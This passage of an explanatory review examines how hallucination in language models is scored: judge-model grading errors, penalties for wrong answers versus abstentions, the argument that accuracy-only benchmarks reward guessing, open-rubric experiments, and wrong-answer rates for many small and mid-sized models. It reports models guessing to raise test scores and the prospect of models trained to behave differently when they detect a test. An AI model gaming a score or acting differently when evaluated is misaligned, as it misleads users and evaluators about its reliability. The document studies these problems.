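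Keys that leave out valid answers do more damage, especially when a program accepts only an exact match. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact matching with human judgment on 141 answers from Qwen3-8B and a larger model to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third set. People accepted 115 of the answers, but exact matching rejected 48 of those (42%), mostly because the answer was worded differently or the key was incomplete or partly wrong. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Accuracy was 82% by human judgment and 48% by exact matching. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

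Terven and colleagues used exact matching in their study of Qwen3-14B, then reviewed 150 of the outputs. The program had scored 40 correct outputs as errors, but all 64 outputs it had scored as correct were correct. They had selected the outputs to cover different kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not the program's overall error rate. Still, both studies suggest that exact matching understates models' accuracy.

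A judge model recognizes different wordings of an answer, but it may still reject a valid answer that the key omits. Feng and colleagues tested this on an older collection of answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A judge given only the reference answers rejected 19.8% of the factually correct answers and accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones. The team's own grader, which also used Wikipedia passages retrieved using the question alone, rejected 8.2% of the correct answers and accepted 7.3% of the wrong ones.

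The effect of the judge's errors on a model's score depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers every question, and the first judge grades it with the error rates above. If its true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy is 0.60 × 0.802 + 0.40 × 0.027, or about 49%. If its true accuracy is 10%, its measured accuracy is about 10.5%, because the wrong answers marked correct nearly offset the correct answers marked wrong. The gap between a strong and a weak model therefore looks smaller than it is. The effect should be weaker on SimpleQA, whose questions allow fewer valid answers.

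### Hedged and partial answers

Answers that are not clearly right or wrong are harder for judges to grade, and the grade often depends on the instructions. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing new information in a model's parameters, graded SimpleQA with shorter instructions that count an incomplete answer as incorrect and a vague one as not attempted. The original instructions are less strict about incomplete answers. For example, they count a response as not attempted if it names one of Obama's daughters and admits to not knowing the other. Two teams using different instructions can therefore report different wrong-answer rates for the same responses.

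*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found similar strictness on legal questions. The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. In 10.8% of cases, it rejected an answer that people accepted, for example because the answer was accurate but not specific enough. In the other 0.9%, it accepted an answer that people rejected.

Answers with an added claim are even harder to grade. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared a judge model's grades with the author's on questions that the available material answered only in part. At first, the two agreed on 28 of 30 items. After the author introduced a separate grade for a good answer with an extra claim, they agreed on 18 of 30 items in a new sample. Five of the 12 disagreements were the author's mistakes, so people also find these cases difficult. With clearer rules, agreement was 20 or 22 of 30, depending on the judge model.

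Technical failures in grading can also change the rates. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counted any response that the judge failed to grade properly as not attempted. If the response was wrong, the model looks more cautious than it was.

### How often judges disagree with people

Judge models do well on short questions with one answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses and disagreed with two of the grades. Moon's check is more relevant to small models because it used replies that open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave to TriviaQA and PopQA questions. The main judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies. A second judge model agreed on 95.4%, and a text-matching program on only 83.8%. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement on questions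 with a single answer, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports about 92%.

High overall agreement can hide errors that are concentrated in one type of answer or one model. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) shows both problems, though riddles allow more valid answers than most factual questions. Individual judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people considered simply correct, but 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the key. They were also lenient towards strong models. Two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Such errors don't cancel out when researchers compare models, so a gap of one or two points means little unless someone has checked that the judge treats both models alike.

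### False claims inside abstentions

For *PhantomBench*, the test with invented concepts, researchers made more than 60,000 concepts by recombining parts of real names, as in "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". The test needs no answer key because its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only has to decide whether a response abstains. On 120 sample responses, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as often as they agreed with one another.

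When a question asks about an invented concept, any answer that treats the concept as real is wrong. Accuracy in the usual sense is therefore zero, and the wrong-answer rate equals the hallucination rate. That rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters treated the concept as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant.

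The researchers tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones by comparing abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated fairly strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.755) and much less with those on common ones (0.322).

Grading answers only as "abstained" or "did not abstain" misses false statements within abstentions. The researchers checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false statements in 11 (17.2%). All 11 were among the 23 abstentions (35.9%) that made specific claims about related things, so nearly half of those 23 contained something false. Even if the 64 were a random sample, the true share of abstentions with false information could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

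SimpleQA's grades also miss errors outside the reference answer. If a question asks when a bridge opened, and the model says it doesn't know but names the wrong architect, the response counts as "not attempted" because the architect is not part of the reference answer.

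## Scoring that penalises wrong answers more than refusals

Accuracy gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that invents a date scores the same as one that says "I don't know". A scoring rule can separate the two by deducting points for wrong answers. The larger the deduction, the more likely an answer must be to be right for it to score better on average than abstaining.

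### The threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means that *p* must exceed the threshold

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*).

The table applies the rule to two answers. The first is "1932", from the earlier made-up bridge example. The model gave that answer with a probability of 8%, and we assume this is also its chance of being right. The second answer has an 80% chance of being right.

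| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score, 8% chance | Expected score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.08 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.84 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.68 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.20 | −1.00 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with an 8% chance of being right is worth making. When the penalty is *L* = 9, a model should withhold an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

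A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to each answer in a group but gets only half of them right. At *L* = 3, it will give all of them, because 80% confidence implies an average gain of 0.20 points per answer, but it will actually lose an average of 1 point per answer (0.5 − 0.5 × 3). A score with a penalty therefore measures both a model's knowledge and how well its choice to answer or refuse tracks that knowledge. Over a whole test, the score is positive only if the model's accuracy on attempted questions is above *t*.

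### Rejected characters, exam marks and c@1

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studies machines that sort patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below a cutoff, which depends on how heavily errors are penalised relative to rejections. With the points above, a rejection scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + *L* points less, so Chow's cutoff is 1 − 1/(1 + *L*), which equals *t*.

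OpenAI mentions that some standardized tests also discourage blind guessing, by deducting marks for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, the usual deduction is 1/(*k* − 1) of a point. This sets the threshold for answering at 1/*k*, the chance of picking the right option blindly, so blind guesses neither gain nor lose on average. Until 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point on its five-option questions, for a threshold of 20%. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of being right and gained on average by guessing.

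Peñas and Rodrigo took a different approach in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011). Their measure for question-answering programs, c@1, has no deduction for errors but gives credit for abstentions. Each unanswered question earns the program's overall accuracy. With *c* right answers and *a* abstentions out of *N* questions,

c@1 = (*c* + *a* × *c*/*N*) / *N* = (*c*/*N*) × (1 + *a*/*N*).

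Under c@1, a program that abstains on every question scores 0 because its accuracy is 0. On a long test, answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above about *c*/(*N* + *a*), where *c* is the number of correct answers, *N* the number of questions and *a* the number of abstentions. This threshold is about 10% for a program that has 10% accuracy and hardly ever abstains. So c@1 shares the F-score's drawback that a program gains more from guessing when it knows less.

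### Two OpenAI models under three penalties

The two OpenAI models in the earlier example were GPT-5-mini with thinking on and the older o4-mini. The table shows OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for both models and the scores these results imply per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, thinking | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 | 33 |
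| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 | 24 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini is two points ahead of GPT-5-mini on accuracy. Their scores, 24 − 75*L* for o4-mini and 22 − 26*L* for GPT-5-mini, are equal at *L* = 2/49, or about 0.04. If a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right one does good, GPT-5-mini is the better choice.

The model that always abstains scores higher than both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini at *L* = 1 and *L* = 3. GPT-5-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted (22 of 48), just under the 50% needed to break even at *L* = 1, and o4-mini was right on 24%. Much of this is because SimpleQA selects hard questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 easy and hard questions, the model gets 136 wrong and scores +73 per 100 questions at *L* = 1 and +46 at *L* = 3. On the hard questions alone, where its error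 rate is 60%, the same model scores −20 and −140. A negative score on a hard test doesn't mean people would be better off without the model in everyday use.

InfoQ (2025) presented the fall in wrong answers, from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for GPT-5-mini, as a sign that OpenAI's work on hallucinations had succeeded. But the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *Nature* as a revised version of their 2025 paper, reports a later experiment that helps to separate these differences. When both models were run on SimpleQA again, the figures were somewhat different. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%.

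The researchers then repeated the test, telling the models to guess when unsure because only right answers would count. o4-mini's results hardly changed (20.2% right). GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer the questions.

In the experiment, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per 100 instead of abstaining. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 6 of these right, a success rate of about 9%. Those guesses would raise its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.1.

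### AA-Omniscience and its net score

AA-Omniscience, the test of expert knowledge described earlier, has a penalty of *L* = 1 in its main score. Jackson and colleagues grouped its 42 topics into six domains, which they chose because these account for 44% of US wages and because people who work in them increasingly use language models. The program that generated the questions ran on GPT-5, which they acknowledge could favour related models. The main score, which they called the Omniscience Index and the company now calls the net score, is

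net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *i* is the number of wrong answers and *p* the number of partially correct ones. It runs from −100 to 100. Partially correct answers count zero, as abstentions do. The net score equals accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, so a reader can work it out from accuracy and the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with the 16% accuracy and 22% wrong-answer rate calculated earlier, has a net score of about −6.

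The instructions tell the model to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They give no numbers, so a model cannot work out that the threshold for answering is 50%. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right would be following the instructions but would miss points. The instructions probably also make wrong answers less common than in everyday use, since few people put such a warning before a question.

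Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the score, but no real model did this. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They suggest that a later edition could lower the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5, which would reduce the confidence threshold for answering to one third. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

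Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October 2026. It removed saturated questions and those in the public sample, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes on its results page to the changed questions, not to the models. For example, a model with 50 right and 30 wrong answers out of 100 has a net score of +20. If the revision removes 20 questions the model got right, it has 30 right and 30 wrong out of 80, for a net score of 0. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. A model that never answers still scores 0, so it ranks higher on the harder set.

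The public sample originally contained 600 questions, which raised the risk that developers would train on them. There is little sign that such training distorted the scores. When the new version came out, Artificial Analysis compared net scores on public and private questions for 86 models. The correlation between the two was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### The argument that tests keep models guessing

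Jackson and colleagues gave a reason for the penalty when they launched the test: grading without one encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. Kalai and colleagues develop this into an argument about why confident wrong answers survive post-training. Pretraining leaves a model prone to errors on facts that its training text mentions only once, as they show in a theorem. Developers know several ways to reduce such errors afterwards. According to the paper, these methods don't catch on because

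- most tests give abstentions no credit,
- on such a test, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining, and
- developers select models for their test scores.

If all of this is true, development will favour models that guess, even if nobody wants them to. Three of the paper's four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, so they know how a developer chooses models, but the paper gives no evidence from inside the company about it.

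### What tests award for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined the ten tests that made up four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The ten include graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics, repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

The exception is WildBench, in which judge models grade responses to real user chats from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" may therefore get a lower grade than an invented answer.

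Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that measuring calibration does not replace a penalty for wrong answers. A model could invent every answer, state 0% confidence in each and have no calibration error. A user who ignored the confidence figures would still be misled every time.

Ten tests are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI have quoted results from many of them when releasing models, so they are a reasonable choice. The researchers also mention a counterexample from the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards, a test of social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer.

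For some tasks, it makes sense not to penalize failed attempts. Jackson and colleagues give the example of writing new software features, where an attempt that might not work can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks when a bridge opened usually can't tell from the answer whether it is right.

Scoring has also changed since 2025. Kalai and colleagues cite a net score with *L* = 1 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes both accuracy and the non-hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience. That might seem to reward guessing, since accuracy counts twice as much, but it mostly doesn't. For a model with accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, one more answer raises the weighted sum only if its chance of being right is above about

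1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*).

The threshold is 50% for a model with 20% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate, and 71% for one with 60% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate. For these two models, this part of the index therefore discourages guessing at least as much as the net score does. The claim that abstentions earn nothing fairly described the main leaderboards in 2025, but it is no longer true of all of them.

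The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Someone looking for ideas in a pub quiz loses little from a wrong suggestion and would want *L* close to 0. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift, where an error could injure people. They consider the 50% threshold of the net score better than no threshold, but not right for every use. OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any positive *L*. A leaderboard with a single penalty will therefore favour models that are too cautious for some users and too bold for others.

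### Why guessing never costs anything on such a test

The claim that abstaining is never the best choice is the threshold rule at *L* = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove it for any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Whatever a test-taker believes, at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, however small. Giving that answer has an expected score above 0, while abstaining scores 0.

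The gain from guessing depends on how likely a guess is to be right, which varies a great deal between tests. A blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, which adds less than 0.3 points per 100 questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing adds 25 points. The incentive to guess is strongest on multiple-choice tests and fairly weak on open questions about obscure facts, but guessing can still decide a ranking when scores are close. In the repeat of the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points by guessing, more than the 4.6 points by which it had trailed o4-mini.

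The proof describes the best strategy for getting a high test score. It doesn't show that models follow this strategy, because the incentive to score well can affect a model only through the people who train it and choose which version to release.

### Whether developers select for scores

The evidence is thinnest on this point. Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimize test scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. As support, they list the tests that Google and OpenAI report when they release models. This shows that the companies care about the scores, but not that the scores ever led them to drop a version that abstained more.

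A direct test would train one model twice, keeping the versions with the highest accuracy in one run and those with the highest score under a penalty for wrong answers in the other. If the argument is right, the first run should end with more wrong answers. The paper contains no such experiment. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is weak evidence against a strong form of the claim, because the company publicized the model's high abstention rate even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. But the gap was only two points, and a company might be less willing to accept a larger loss on a better-known test.

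Developers may also prefer models that guess because people may dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA, and a user who met that many refusals in a day might well switch to a product that answered more often, even if it was usually wrong on the same questions. The WildBench instructions reflect a similar view of what helps a user. If user preference matters more to developers than test scores, changing the tests will achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope. The two explanations are hard to separate from outside a company, because both predict models that guess.

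### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes its scoring rule. The penalty can then vary between questions, so nobody has to choose a single value for all uses. A model that does well at every penalty can adjust how often it abstains.

In their main experiment, they expressed the rule as a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, so the best strategy is the same as with a penalty. They chose the reward because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A smaller trial that described a penalty instead gave similar results.

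They tested this in February 2026 on four frontier models, using all of SimpleQA. They also wanted to know whether the scores would lead a developer to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces wrong answers. In this check, the model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it replies "I don't know".

Each cell in the table shows the score without the check, then with it. The first two columns of scores use the same responses and differ only in the penalty.

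| Model | No rule stated, *L* = 0 | No rule stated, *L* = 1 | *L* = 0 stated | *L* = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

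With the check, GPT-5's wrong-answer rate (the difference between the first two scores) fell from 44% to 14%. For every 100 questions, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. Someone who looks only at accuracy would see only the loss of the 7 right answers and reject the check. All four models lost accuracy in this way.

A penalty for wrong answers reverses that decision, even if the model isn't told about it. In the second column, the check helps every model, although the questions didn't state a scoring rule. Stating the rule also changes how the models answer. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the *L* = 1 rule. Claude Opus 4.5 responded most to the instruction to guess, which raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

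Kalai and colleagues conclude that with open rubrics the method helps at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining is pointless when wrong answers carry no penalty, so at zero they replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The resulting gains of one or two points show that two attempts are slightly better than one, not that a method for reducing wrong answers can do well on a test that counts only right ones.

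At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though the questions included the rule, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A model that applied the rule and judged its chances well would not score below zero over so many questions. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. The check can make a large difference at these penalties. If the responses Gemini 3 Pro gave with no rule stated are scored at *L* = 3, the rounded figures in the table give about −0.13 without the check and +0.34 with it.

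### From the test to the user

Users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A good result with an open rubric shows that a model can decline to answer when told to, but a person who just asks when a bridge opened gets the model's default behaviour. The company behind an app could add a confidence threshold to the hidden instructions before each chat, and set it higher for medical questions than for trivia. Without such an instruction, users benefit only if training with stated penalties also changes how the model behaves when no penalty is stated, which the experiment did not test.

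A developer could also train a model to abstain only on the test. Open rubrics make this easier, because a sentence about points for right and wrong answers clearly signals a test. Kalai and colleagues consider some of this desirable. Students guess more in exams than in everyday life, and the researchers want models to make the same distinction instead of always behaving as if in an exam. But evaluators then need to measure wrong answers on plain questions as well. Even without such training, results may not carry over from tests to products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which includes AA-Omniscience among its tests, warns of a mismatch between the interface developers use for testing and the chatbots the public uses.

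A model that abstains more often may also abstain on the wrong questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the right answer, abstention rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average. How often a model abstained therefore had little to do with whether it could have answered correctly.

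*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) ran a similar test on eleven models. The instructions allowed them to answer "none" when no option was right, but they still chose a wrong option in 12% to 97.5% of these cases, depending on the model. A list of options may make a model more likely to pick one, so the rates could differ for open questions. Still, permission to abstain was clearly not enough to prevent wrong answers from most of these models.

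Small models may need more explicit instructions than the four frontier models did. Moon's tests of small open models, mentioned earlier, used the open-rubric template with 12 model versions and 1,000 questions. Some prompts stated a threshold, some told the model never to abstain and some gave no rule. One format also told the model to reply with only its answer or the words "I abstain", an instruction that had made a difference in a pilot. A small model's abstention rate can therefore depend on both the penalty and whether the prompt tells it how to abstain.

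## How often small and mid-sized models are wrong

On hard factual tests, most current models with up to about 40 billion parameters give many more wrong answers than right ones. The number of wrong answers depends heavily on how readily a model abstains, which differs between models. The same model can also abstain often on one test and hardly at all on another.

The most detailed recent figures come from *Jais 3*, the November 2026 report on the Arabic-centred models mentioned earlier. The developers compare their own models with rivals and present a low rate of wrong answers as one of their models' main strengths, but they also report results for another setting in which much of that advantage disappears.

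### Twenty-five models on two hard tests

The Jais team tested 25 open-weight models with about 1 to 36 billion parameters, including five Jais 3 models. The models answered the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and the 600 public questions of AA-Omniscience from memory. Models that can think before answering did so at a high setting. Gemma 4 26B A4B judged the answers, which could favour the other Gemma models.

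The report's published rates are hard to compare directly, so the table below converts them into outcomes per 100 questions. For AA-Omniscience, the report gives the accuracy *A* and the non-hallucination rate *NH*, which is how often a model abstains when it doesn't answer correctly. The share of wrong answers is therefore (1 − *A*)(1 − *NH*).

For SimpleQA Verified, it gives the F-score instead of accuracy. A model with accuracy *A* abstains on (1 − *A*) × *NH* of the questions. Putting this into the formula for the F-score gives

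F = 2*A* / [2 − (1 − *A*) × *NH*],

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = F(2 − *NH*) / (2 − F × *NH*).

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, has an F-score of 0.078 and a non-hallucination rate of 0.055. Together these imply that it answers 7.6% of the questions correctly and about 87% wrongly (0.924 × 0.945).

| Model | AA-Omniscience: right | AA-Omniscience: wrong | SimpleQA Verified: right | SimpleQA Verified: wrong |
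|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | | | | |
| Jais-3-0.9B | 4.8 | 14.2 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 9.5 | 55.3 | 3.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 9.7 | 43.8 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 15.2 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.5 | 21.0 | 2.8 | 28.7 |
| Jais-3-7B | 14.8 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 11.2 | 73.2 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8 | 63.2 | 11.4 | 85.2 |
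| **Mid-sized** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.3 | 63.2 | 5.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.5 | 67.0 | 10.2 | 89.1 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 29.5 | 47.5 | 21.5 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.5 | 59.7 | 10.6 | 79.6 |
| Jais-3-32B | 15.2 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 20.5 | 64.0 | 9.7 | 85.2 |
| Jais-3-MoVA-36B | 16.5 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 10.4 |

The remaining responses are abstentions or, on AA-Omniscience, partly right answers. The margin of sampling error is at most about ±4 points for AA-Omniscience and ±3 points for SimpleQA Verified. The AA-Omniscience figures are for the original public questions, so they cannot be compared with scores on the current version, 1.1.

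The table leaves out nine of the 25 models, mostly older or more specialized ones, which did no better overall. Of the 20 models outside the Jais 3 family, 16 got more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 18 of the 20 got at least three quarters wrong. The two exceptions were the small Gemma models for phones, E2B and E4B.

Both tests use deliberately hard questions, so Qwen3.5-4B's wrong-answer rate of 87% does not mean that it gets 87% of people's ordinary questions wrong.

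### Models that know about the same

Qwen3.5-4B and Jais-3-3.7B are almost the same size. On the 600 questions in AA-Omniscience, Qwen gave 92 correct answers and Jais gave 91. But Qwen gave 372 wrong answers, about two and a half times as many as Jais, which gave 151.

Gemma 4 12B answered 18.3% of the 600 questions correctly, compared with 10.5% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B, but it was also wrong on about 63%, compared with 21%. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 22% of the 12B model's were right, compared with 33% of E4B's.

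Within this range of sizes, more parameters mostly brought more right answers without reducing the wrong ones. From Qwen3.5-2B to Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 9.5% to 25.5%, and the wrong-answer rate rose from 55% to 67%. The larger models abstained less, and this more than offset what they had gained in knowledge. (The 27B model also belongs to a newer generation, so size is not the only difference.)

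Only the two largest Jais models in the table gave more right answers than wrong ones on AA-Omniscience, for net scores just above zero. Jais-3-32B was right on 15.2% of questions and wrong on 12.2%. It often declined to answer, but almost half of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Short descriptions of random subjects

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with longer answers, provides another pair of models with similar knowledge. It picks random subjects from Wikidata and prompts a model to write an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each of 25 models answered 150 questions in each of ten runs.

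The program first checks whether a response is about the right subject, by comparing its meaning and wording with the subject's Wikipedia description. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both from 2024, passed this check equally often, in 38.8% of their responses. In the rest, they behaved quite differently:

| | About the right subject | Abstained | Did not match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
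| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |

Robertson and colleagues count the responses in the last column as hallucinations. These responses describe something else or invent a description, such as a biography of a person the model has no information about. Gemma produced almost twice as many as Llama, mainly because it hardly ever abstained.

A response about the right subject can still contain false statements, so the program looks for the three requested facts in each response that passes the first check. It found about 52% of these facts wrong or missing for both models. Since the two models are also close on this measure, a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap between 30.0% and 58.7%. The figures are rough, because the first check agreed with human judgment in only 79% of cases and the second in 88%.

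Three mid-sized models with 20 to 32 billion parameters did no better at identifying the subject. They described the right one in 22% to 36% of their responses, calculated from the published rates. GPT-oss-20B, which abstained on 56% of the questions, had the lowest rate. This test is also much harder than everyday use, because random Wikidata items include many obscure paintings, companies and people.

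### The same model on another test or setting

A model's tendency to abstain varies between tests, so one test can't measure it. *Jais 3* reports that Fanar-2-27B had a non-hallucination rate of 47% on AA-Omniscience but only 2% on SimpleQA Verified. Qwen3.5-4B and Muse-Glimmer-30B also abstained much more readily on AA-Omniscience. Gemma 4 E2B abstained more readily on SimpleQA Verified, where its rate was 83%, compared with 51% on AA-Omniscience. Because the differences go in both directions, a result on one test can't simply be adjusted to predict the other.

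Some of this may be due to the prompts, since the original AA-Omniscience instructions encourage abstaining. The Jais team didn't include the wording of its prompts in its account of the tests, so it is unclear how much the prompts contributed. The subjects also differ, and a model might recognize gaps in its knowledge of contract law more easily than gaps in its knowledge of album release dates. Partly right answers also slightly raise the non-hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

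The language of a question affects how often a model answers wrongly, even when the facts are the same. The Jais team also used Arabic translations of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions. Jais-3-32B answered 8% of the questions wrongly in English and 29% in Arabic, while its correct answers rose only from 3% to 5%. It therefore declined fewer questions in Arabic, the language its developers had adapted it for.

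The largest changes came from the thinking setting. The team repeated the tests with Jais 3 at low effort and the other thinking models at their lowest setting. The table shows wrong answers per 100 questions for five models, again calculated from the published rates.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified: high effort | SimpleQA Verified: low effort | AA-Omniscience: high effort | AA-Omniscience: low effort |
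|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-3-3.7B | 12 | 92 | 25 | 68 |
| Jais-3-32B | 8 | 91 | 12 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87 | 92 | 62 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 17 | 4 | 44 | 76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89 | 93 | 67 | 27 |

At low effort, all the Jais 3 models almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA Verified. Their non-hallucination rates, which had been 80% or higher, fell below 3%, and their advantage over Qwen3.5-4B on this test disappeared. On AA-Omniscience they kept some of their tendency to abstain, though the 3.7B model kept less of it than the 32B one.

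Among the other models, less thinking did not always lead to more guessing. Gemma 4 E2B guessed less on SimpleQAVerified but much more on AA-Omniscience. Qwen3.8-27B gave far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience at low effort, but its accuracy also fell from 25.5% to 13.0%. Thinking takes time and battery power, so people with a phone or an old laptop have good reason to switch it off. A wrong-answer rate measured with thinking on may be a poor guide to how often the model is wrong when they use it.

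Jais 3's caution also loses it some right answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Jais-3-32B was right on 8.8% of the questions at low effort and 2.6% at high effort. With more thinking, it gave about 82 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 6 of its 9 right ones. Under almost any penalty for wrong answers, it would score better at high effort. But it was right on only 24% of the questions it still attempted, so it did not limit itself to questions it was likely to get right.

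### A model built into Apple devices

People choose and download the models above, but Apple supplies a model of about 3 billion parameters with its devices, and outside developers can use it in their apps. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested this model on a laptop through Apple's developer interface. They compared it with three open models of similar size, which ran on a server.

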